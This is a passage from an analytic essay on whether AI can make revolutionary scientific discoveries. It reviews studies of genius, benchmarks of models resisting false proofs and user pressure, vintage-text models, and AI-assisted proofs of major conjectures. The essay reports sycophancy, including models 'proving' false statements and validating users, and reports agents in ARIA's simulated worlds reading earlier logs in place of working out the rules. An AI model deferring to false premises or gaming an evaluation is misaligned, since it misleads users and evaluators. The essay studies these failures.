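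Barbara McClintock was following her data, though Wolf writes that colleagues criticised her for "weird thinking". In the 1940s she traced changing colour patterns in maize kernels to pieces of DNA that moved within the chromosomes, when most geneticists thought that genes stayed in place. She won a Nobel Prize for this discovery in 1983. The historian Nathaniel Comfort disputes the usual story that nobody believed her. He argues in *The Tangled Field* (2001) that geneticists accepted the movement in maize fairly soon but doubted her larger theory that it controlled how organisms develop. She was already a leading geneticist and had joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 1944.

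### Katalin Karikó and the wait for acceptance

mRNA carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, which then made the protein it encoded, so the idea of using it as medicine was already available. One large obstacle was that injected mRNA caused inflammation.

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on mRNA for years without winning the grants she needed, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She and the immunologist Drew Weissman later noticed that another type of RNA, which cells modify chemically, did not cause the inflammation that lab-made mRNA did. In 2005 they reported that mRNA with similar modifications largely escaped the immune reaction. Few people paid attention at first. Both main mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used such a modification, and Karikó and Weissman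 won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

Karikó's story involves three delays. The first was finding out why mRNA caused inflammation, which took experiments that a larger number of talented researchers might have done sooner. The second was finding a way to get mRNA into cells, which a vaccine also required and other researchers developed. The third, the lack of grants, is the one Amodei has in mind, and more people with good ideas would not have shortened it.

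Karikó's case is relevant to Wolf's argument because she continued her research after experts had turned her down. She disagreed with them about what was worth funding, not about textbook science. An AI scientist that deferred to reviewers would have stopped, however able it was.

### Is discovery a matter of skill?

Amodei's first reason for thinking intelligence is scarce is that the same people often make several major discoveries. Zhang, for example, helped develop optogenetics before he worked on CRISPR, so he had a part in two of the seven entries on Amodei's list. But individual stories can support almost any view of genius, so it helps to look at large numbers of scientists.

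In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues looked at 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any one in between. Scientists tend to have their greatest success fairly early only because they publish more papers then.

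They described the citations $c$ of a paper by scientist $i$ as

$$c = Q_i \, p,$$

where $p$ is the luck of that paper, which varies in the same way for everyone, and $Q_i$ is a number that belongs to the scientist. $Q_i$ stayed roughly constant through a career, so some people reliably get more out of equally lucky ideas.

This supports Amodei's view that success reflects something lasting in the person, but it doesn't show that this is intelligence, because $Q_i$ could also include a famous laboratory, a popular field or good taste in problems. The random timing is some evidence against Wolf's view, because if absorbing a field's beliefs made scientists less original, their later papers should have been less likely to be their best. But the study begins with scientists' first publications, so it would miss any originality they had already lost at school.

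School and test results bear more directly on whether originality is separate from intelligence. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 1,586 Americans for over 25 years in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008). All had scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test by age 13. Even among those with the same level of degree, higher scorers were more likely to earn a patent or publish a scientific paper.

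So more ability kept helping, at least in this range. That counts against the idea that being good at tests makes people unoriginal. However, the children took a test meant for much older students, so it measured reasoning more than the skill Wolf describes, which is guessing what a teacher wants. Also, most patents and papers fall far short of a paradigm shift.

Marks and admission tests predict later marks better than they predict research. Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones combined results on 82,659 graduate students in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (2001). Scores on this American admission test predicted students' grades moderately well, but their research output and citations only weakly. This fits Wolf's weaker claim, that good marks do not make someone original. Selection must explain part of the weak correlation,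 since graduate students have already been admitted partly on their scores, and it may also help explain Wolf's own career.

### Unusual combinations

Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They looked at which journals each paper cited together, and compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if they shuffled the citations at random. The score for a pair was

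$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread among the shuffled versions. A high score means a conventional pair and a low one an unusual pair. They called a paper conventional if its median pair scored high, and novel if its most unusual pairs scored low. They then counted how many papers of each type became hits, meaning the 5% with the most citations.

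| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional | 9.1% hits | 5.8% hits |
| Less conventional | 5.3% hits | 2.1% hits |

The most successful papers added a few unusual combinations to a highly conventional base. A model that has read every field should be good at finding such combinations, which makes Wolf's phrase "filling in the interpolation gaps" sound less like a criticism. But these papers were the top 5% of 17.9 million, or about 900,000, while the paradigm shifts Wolf has in mind happen once or twice a year. The study describes good, influential science, and a few dozen revolutionary discoveries could follow a different pattern without changing its results.

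### Simultaneous discovery

Two or more people often make the same discovery at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. CRISPR research provides later examples, with three groups making the same discovery in 2005 and two making another in 2012. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions depend on the knowledge a culture has built up as well as on mental ability. Their list cannot show how common such cases are, because they did not count discoveries that only one person made, and some of the discoveries they grouped together are only roughly the same.

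When several people reach an idea independently, it was probably within reach of a capable expert, and nobody needed a unique kind of mind. This weakens Wolf's case for the discoveries on the list. It also creates a difficulty for Amodei. Suppose that a discovery becomes possible and that, over the next few years, an average of $\mu$ researchers would reach it independently. The chance that at least one does is

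$$1 - e^{-\mu}.$$

If $\mu$ is 1, the chance is 63%. With ten times as many equally good researchers, $\mu$ is 10 and the chance is nearly 100%. They would therefore make only about 1.6 times as many discoveries from the same stock, and the rest of their effort would duplicate those discoveries. The discoveries would come much sooner, but the country of geniuses would then have to wait for new data and instruments to make others possible, as Mojica waited for the databases. To keep up a tenfold rate for 5 to 10 years, AI must also supply the data and instruments ten times as fast.

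### From people to machines

None of this evidence bears directly on whether present training methods will produce originality. A child who does well in a mathematics test may also be curious and stubborn, but a model with the same score may not be. Histories of science also mostly record the stubborn researchers who were right. For every researcher like Mojica, a hundred others may have spent ten years on a pattern that meant nothing, so his example is not evidence of how often a model should ignore expert opinion. Nobody can rerun 1904 to see whether Lorentz would drop the ether on a second attempt. Researchers can come closer to such an experiment with models, by training one only on texts from before a discovery and running it repeatedly.

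## Evidence from controlled tests of questioning, dissent and originality

At the end of his essay, Wolf lists four abilities that he thinks tests of scientific AI should measure instead of exam scores:

- challenging the knowledge in its own training data
- taking bold counterfactual approaches
- making general proposals based on tiny hints
- asking non-obvious questions that lead to new research

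He does not say how to score them, and no existing test covers all four. Researchers have run experiments on each, but usually for another purpose, such as finding out whether people can trust a chatbot with a proof.

### Challenging what a model has learned

Researchers can test whether a model will dissent by asking it to prove something false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics contests and used an LLM to make each one false but plausible. For example, one contest asked for every function satisfying a certain equation, and the altered version asked for a proof that a nonzero solution exists. A medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the results and kept 504. Petrov and colleagues then counted how often ten models "proved" the false statements.

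GPT-5, the best of the ten models, accepted false statements 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, did so 70% of the time. Lack of ability was part of the cause. GPT-5 accepted the false version of a proof problem 21.5% of the time when it could solve the true version, and 47.7% when it could not. Habit was also part of the cause, since DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by about 34 percentage points when it was prompted to check the statement first.

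*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same group at ETH Zurich, includes a harder version of this test. It uses 87 false statements adapted from abstracts of research papers that appeared between February and April 2026. A model passes by rejecting the statement or admitting that it cannot prove it. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on genuine research-level questions.

| Model | False statements resisted | Research questions solved |
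|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of the questions, but GPT-5.4 resisted more than twice as many false statements. This fits Wolf's weaker claim that good marks do not guarantee independence. But from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share of questions solved rose by 7 points while resistance to false statements rose by 34, so developers can evidently improve resistance quickly without a new kind of model.

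*QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a case in which o3-deep-research, given a false statement in algebra, did all the work needed to refute it but missed the refutation and declared the statement proved.

Outside mathematics, testers often question an answer and see whether the model abandons it. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Newer models seem to resist such simple pressure. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models almost never mirrored the user's opinion, retracted a correct answer or accepted a false premise. But in a small set of cases where people described a quarrel that other readers had judged to be their own fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 still offered validation 80% of the time. A different prompting method cut this to zero.

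Scores like these also depend on the tester's script. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, each benchmark never varies how many times the tester pushes back, what words the tester uses, or whether the tester suggests another answer. A low score on one script may therefore be a poor predictor of the score on another.

In all these tests the model must contradict a user, and accepted knowledge usually supports the model, so they bear little on Wolf's original complaint that models defer to textbooks. The economist Toda came closer to testing that complaint in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), by giving several models a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, but one of its propositions is false because the proof overlooks the possibility that an economy's capital shrinks to nothing. Toda and a co-author had published the correction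 that same month.

Every model initially endorsed the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash defended the famous paper's proof against a series of correct objections from Toda and gave way only when Toda uploaded the published correction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did much better. It agreed that the weak step did not follow once Toda pointed to it, and after several more prompts it built a counterexample different from the published one.

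These were single conversations, and economists had missed the error for 40 years, so the models' first verdicts may show only that the error was hard to see. On another flawed paper, from 1992, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the mistake at once and gave a proof that Toda thought more elegant than the published correction. But that correction came out in 2023 and may have been in the model's training data.

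More recent models have exposed mistakes by experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without web access. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions, found subtle mistakes in them, and concluded that GPT-6 Astra had been right in all of those cases.

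GPT-6 Astra had not seen the specialists' answers, so the result is stronger evidence of its accuracy than of whether it would hold out against an expert. Some of the other agents followed published work when they should not have. In a problem about four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used a paper's formulas that hold only in five dimensions. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a paper although the question specified different data, a mistake it did not make without web access. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so these examples do not show how often such mistakes occur.

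GPT-6 Astra also erred in the other direction. Without web access, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible. This kind of error matters a great deal for Wolf's purpose, because most of what textbooks teach is true. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of accepted claims is false, and that a model challenges a share $h$ of the false claims and a share $f$ of the true ones. The share of its challenges that are correct is

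$$\frac{q\,h}{q\,h + (1-q)\,f}.$$

If 1% of accepted claims are false, and the model challenges 70% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, about 12% of its challenges are correct. A laboratory that followed up every challenge would waste its time on about seven out of eight. A test made up only of false statements measures $h$ but not $f$, so a model that refused to prove anything would get full marks on the 87 research statements. Petrov and colleagues partly avoided this by also testing models on the true versions of their problems.

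### Bold counterfactual approaches

Counterfactual reasoning means changing an assumption and working out what would follow. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested an early form of this ability by giving GPT-4 familiar tasks with one rule changed, such as arithmetic in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 usually did better than chance but much worse than on the ordinary versions, which suggested that it relied partly on having seen similar examples.

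*PHYRD* (2026) applies the same idea to theoretical physics research. In 63 of its problems, a model must derive a published result, and in another 43 it must work out what happens to a theory under changed conditions. The remaining failures include gaps in the argument and mistakes about the structure of the theory, as well as algebra errors.

However, the problem setters specify what to change, and choosing what to change is the part of counterfactual thinking that Wolf cares about most. Nobody told Einstein that absolute time was the assumption to give up. A test of this ability would have to present a failing theory and let the model decide which of the theory's assumptions to drop.

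A bold approach is also one that others would not have tried, so it matters how much models' ideas differ. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and more than 70 models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Models from different companies gave very similar answers. Mixing models may therefore add less variety than hoped, though it did help in Wen and colleagues' test of recovering the ideas in new papers.

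A metaphor is not a hypothesis, and a model might be more varied in chemistry than in poetry. But if scientific judgments are anything like as uniform, this would weaken Amodei's country of geniuses even if every member were brilliant. Suppose $n$ copies of a model estimate how promising an idea is, and the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$. Averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging those of

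$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten. That value is only an illustration. Copies that had read different papers or worked on different experiments would probably make less similar errors, and copies can still divide up work on which they all agree.

### General proposals from small hints

Scientists often have to infer a cause from weak signals in messy data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that specialists wrote about real biological datasets. One type of question gives only the gene activity in altered and normal samples and asks which gene researchers had switched off. The answers come from known facts about the samples rather than anyone's interpretation of the data, so a question can have a definite answer even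 if no expert can work it out.

Up to five specialists tried each question. Together they solved 76 and failed to solve the other 23. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered those 23 correctly in 30% of attempts, with five attempts at each. Anthropic studied how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had solved such questions. Sometimes it combined knowledge from so many papers that a person would have had to compile databases to do the same. When its confidence was low, it tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. On one of the easier questions, its prior knowledge led it to the wrong answer.

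Opus 4.6 was also inconsistent on the hard questions. Of those it solved at least once, it solved 44% in at least four of five attempts and another 44% only once or twice. For human-solvable questions, the share solved in at least four attempts was 86%. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a question on each attempt has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. But a biologist without the answer key might get five different answers and not know which was right. Running more copies therefore helps with such questions only if somebody can test the answers.

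The answer to each of these questions is a particular fact, such as a gene or an organ, so they test whether a model can use small hints but not whether it can make general proposals. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026), a British government funder, tests more of this second ability by putting agents into simulated worlds whose hidden rules they must discover. The agents cannot have read about these rules in training, but in early runs, when old logs were visible, they sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of working out the rules from fresh evidence. On one of its two benchmarks, ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports the best run, which favours models whose success varies a lot.

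*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark scientific discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. The problems are realistic, but a model may recognise a discovery despite the rewording, in which case it only has to remember the answer.

The one calculation in TheoPhysEval that no agent solved also required a general proposal from limited evidence. Agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues included it because physicists sometimes have imprecise data and must work back to the physics behind them. They concede that the solution involves a play on the terms of the question, so the failure may be due more to the question than to the agents.

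### Non-obvious questions

Even a hard mathematics benchmark may reward contest skill more than research skill. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that students with Olympiad experience beat PhD researchers on one such benchmark, SOOHAK. The designers attribute this to the time limit of four and a half hours, which favours the short solutions that contests train people to find, and to the wide range of topics, which gives specialists little advantage.

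The best-known trial of machine originality is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers to write project proposals about language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same seven topics. They put all the proposals into a similar style and gave them to 79 expert reviewers without saying who wrote each one. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas more novel, scoring them 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas.

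That result predates Wolf's essay and seemed to contradict it, but the AI's ideas were repetitive. Only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated on a topic were distinct. The human writers also said that their proposals were about average for them. And the reviewers were judging plans, which can look original because nobody has found their flaws yet.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang addressed that last problem in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) by randomly assigning ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers again did not know where the ideas came from. After execution, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, on novelty and excitement as well as effectiveness, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures.

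This is fairly good evidence that the AI of 2024 was better at sounding original than at choosing worthwhile projects. It is much weaker evidence about current models, which are more than two years newer. Si and his colleagues also set the topics, so both the people and the AI were looking for methods within somebody else's area of interest. A project that redefined the area would not have fit the trial.

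The evidence on newer models consists mostly of impressions. Chandra and colleagues write that when they ask agents for new physics problems, the agents dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is equally interesting, and Chandra and colleagues find that current agents do this badly. They have not measured either weakness and say that other physicists may have had different experiences.

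Anthropic reached a similar view after letting Claude Mythos Preview analyze the biology results itself. The model chose to examine whether each success was repeatable, which produced the 86% and 44% above. Anthropic's researcher found the analysis sound but "a little…boring", because it added detail without raising a new question, though she also saw "the seeds of research taste". Her verdict seems slightly harsh, since whether a model can repeat its successes is one of the more useful questions to ask about it, even if an obvious one.

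A scientist who generates questions must also discard most of them. Petrov and colleagues tested whether models reject false ideas that appear to be their own. They asked models for a new theorem, secretly replaced the reply with a false one, and then asked for a proof. Models "proved" the theorems they had supposedly written more often than theorems that came from the user, by up to 15.6 points. The conversation was artificial, and the models were those of 2025, but an AI that invents its own research programme would constantly have to judge its own ideas, and would need to be more critical of them than of other people's.

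### Testing models on discoveries they have not read about

Wolf suggests a single test that would draw on all four abilities. Evaluators would take a recent discovery that the model should not know yet, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and see whether the model starts to ask the right questions. He adds that this is difficult because developers train models on nearly everything people have written.

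According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it artificial general intelligence. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he distinguishes between playing Go and inventing it, as Wolf does.

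The 1911 cutoff makes this partly a test of answering a question that had already been asked. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that nobody in a small closed room could distinguish gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the Sun bends starlight. Astronomers had also known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have Einstein's question and his first attempt at an answer, but would still have extremely difficult work to do. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) also propose rediscovery as a test in *The Einstein Test*, and mention the knowledge available before 1905 as a possible starting point, which would leave more of the question for the model to find.

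Zahavy (2026), also at Google DeepMind, predicts in *LLMs can't jump* that LLMs would fail. He argues that they lack a mechanism for abduction, which is inventing a hypothesis to explain the evidence. His example is general relativity, because so little data required a new theory that its discovery is hard to explain as finding a compact summary of observations. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the obvious way to test it is to train a model on old text.

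Several groups have started to do that. An early example is GPT-1914, described in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). Its makers trained it on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440. It imitated the style of the period better than a modern model, but it was small and its writing was not very coherent. *GPT-1905* has about four times as many weights and learned from about 40 billion tokens. Its training text includes Lorentz's theory of electrons but stops just before special relativity.

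*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a much larger "vintage" model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens, and compares several such models on ARC, a set of school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

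| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | ARC, easy set | ARC, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions may cover things discovered after the old texts were written, so the comparison is a little unfair to the models trained on them. But models that do hardly better than guessing on school science will not derive relativity. If one of them fails Hassabis's test, that is not evidence about whether LLMs in general can make discoveries.

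Models trained only on old text are weak partly because not much of that text exists in digital form, and very little of it is science. In the text for TypewriterLM, papers from Britain's Royal Society make up 0.13%, or about 70 million tokens, while general collections of books make up more than 99%. The text is also in English. Einstein published in German, and the mathematics he needed for general relativity had appeared in French, so an English-only model would miss some of the most important sources. Software that reads scanned pages also makes mistakes, which are likely to be worst in equations.

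talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers a partial remedy, a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of computation in training. If both models failed at a task of similar difficulty, the cause would probably be their size and not the age of the text. But a comparison of two weak models still cannot show what a strong one would do.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because later information can leak into the training text. Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly identified the US president in 1936, although its text was supposed to end in 1930. Library stamps, catalogue entries and later editors' notes can carry information from after the cutoff. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900, so its developers made a stricter version, to which they apply reinforcement learning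 aimed at discovery. Even a one-page summary of relativity could ruin such a test, though at about 500 tokens it would make up only roughly one part in 100 million of TypewriterLM's training text.

Post-training is another source of leaks, because developers usually teach a model to answer questions with examples from people or modern AI, which bring in modern ideas. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building every answer from a passage written before 1913, using only words found in that passage and a short list of common words such as "the". They then measured the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after its cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. This suggests that the cutoff largely worked, but a test based on averages could easily miss one stray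 page about physics.

The way a question is posed can also give away the answer. A tester who shows a model the Michelson–Morley result beside Maxwell's equations and asks it to reconcile them has already done much of the work of choosing the problem, which Wolf thinks is the hard part. A fair test would mix the same clues with thousands of other puzzles from 1904, most of which led to no discovery.

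Testing a strong modern model on discoveries made after its training, as Wolf first suggested, avoids the problem of weak models. Wen and colleagues did roughly this with papers from the summer of 2026, and Toda did it on a very small scale with the correction to Tirole's theorem, though a draft of the correction had been online since July 2025. But developers train new models often, so the period between a model's cutoff and the test is short. If paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year, as Wolf says, a six-month period would contain about one, and nobody would know for years which discovery it was.

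### What no test yet measures

*Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing, or proposing statements worth proving, among the mathematical abilities its tests leave out. The same gap exists in other sciences. No published test gives an agent weeks in a laboratory and records whether it blames the equipment or the theory when its results contradict the textbook. None lets a current model choose its own question in an established field and then follows the work long enough to show whether other scientists build on it.

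Cost is one reason. If one self-chosen question in 1,000 leads to something important, a tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, because

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

The researchers in Si and his colleagues' study spent 100 hours on each idea. At that rate, 3,000 ideas would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. AI agents could do much of this work in computer science, where experiments need no laboratory, but someone would still have to decide which results mattered.

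## Evidence from open problems solved in mathematics and computer science

Wolf predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon produce an exceptionally elegant proof. But he thought a paradigm shift in mathematics would require AI to discover "connections between previously unrelated mathematical fields" and use them to propose a fruitful new area of research, the kind of work that typically wins Fields Medals.

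An AI could link two distant fields to settle an old conjecture and still leave mathematicians with nothing new to study, which would meet only half of this standard. AI settled enough famous conjectures during 2026 that both halves can be examined, although several of the proofs are only weeks old.

### Elegant and ugly proofs

AI has probably produced a few elegant proofs, but its most important ones are ugly. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Orzel describes a talk about a proof that an LLM apparently produced with some prompting from an undergraduate. The speaker found the proof more aesthetically pleasing because its argument unfolded in the right way. Yet its key step was the less attractive of two obvious opening moves. Human mathematicians tend to prefer the other, which involves clever tricks. *Nature* reports that the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman similarly compared an AI result to a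 chess opening that nobody had thought of because of "human aesthetics and convention".

These remarks count somewhat against Wolf's argument that models follow the habits in their training text, because in both cases habit seems to have limited the people more than the model.

The ugly proofs include a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with more than 370 other results. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that she found the paper "so horribly written" that she could not read it without AI help.

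### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to $x$:

$$\pi(x) \approx \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}.$$

There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the formula gives about 3,100 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis, so a proof would confirm them all.

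OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version that limits the error to about $x^\theta$ for some fixed $\theta$ below 1. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one instead uncovered connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, who had helped develop some of its techniques, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

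On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

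Alpöge chose the problem and shaped the approach. In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had noticed two quite different ideas working together in a simplified "toy" setting. He then guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s on an easier counterpart of the hypothesis, which involves counting the points on a curve. Stepanov built a function that equals zero at each of the $N$ points, and does so with multiplicity $m$, meaning that each zero counts $m$ times. If the function can have at most $D$ zeros in total, then

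$$mN \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

A high multiplicity therefore gives a tight limit on the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain $\sqrt{X}$ steps long for primes up to $X$, so primes up to a million would need 1,000 steps. Alpöge expected this one idea to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He admits he had little mastery of some of the mathematics by then, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

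So a person supplied the analogy, the kind of leap Wolf admires, and the model supplied at least one startling idea and much of the technical skill. Lean can confirm the theorem but not who contributed what, so readers have to take the word of a mathematician employed by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The Riemann proof may well meet the half of Wolf's standard that concerns links between fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used a program to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. However, Zador is not a mathematician, and the program sorted the steps partly by file name. A proof of 17 million lines also has more chances to draw on other fields than a short one.

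The case for a new area of research is weaker so far. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But they have barely begun to understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Experts had misjudged what the problem required. Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought it would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. In October Tao thought it was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. If such judgments are this unreliable, nobody can safely say in advance that only a revolutionary thinker could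 solve a particular problem.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009 to find out when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and we count how many times it reads from the string. Quantum computers can need far fewer reads than ordinary ones when the string contains a special pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether the same is true for most random strings.

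If a quantum computer makes $q$ reads, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial $p$ in the input bits, of degree at most $2q$. The influence of bit $i$ measures how much the probability changes when that bit flips:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(p(x) - p(x^{(i)})\right)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a random string and $x^{(i)}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if $p$ varies substantially from string to string, at least one bit must have a fairly large influence. More precisely, the largest influence shrinks no faster than one over some power of the degree.

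In that case an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's answer for most strings after reading a manageable number of bits. It reads the most influential bit, works out the polynomial that remains, and repeats.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it found the proof with its own research system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model.

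The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. PSI's staff built and ran the system and published a complete version of the proof in Lean.

People had tried and failed to prove the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, mentions a 2019 attempt that he blogged about before it turned out to be wrong. The new proof is superb, but it answers a question someone else posed, and its main effect is to rule out a class of quantum speedups that most experts already doubted. Aaronson himself had predicted the result.

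### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest network that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding one in 1926, and computer scientists have looked for faster methods ever since.

One simple method sorts the links by cost, then adds each in turn unless it would close a loop. Sorting $m$ links takes roughly $m \log_2 m$ comparisons, or about 30 billion for a billion links. The ideal is linear time, in which the work is a fixed multiple of $m$. By 1995 researchers had achieved this on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came within a very slowly growing factor of linear time without randomness, but nobody could remove that factor.

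Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed it in November 2026. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the work. Astra therefore contributed more of the main ideas than Claude did in Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof.

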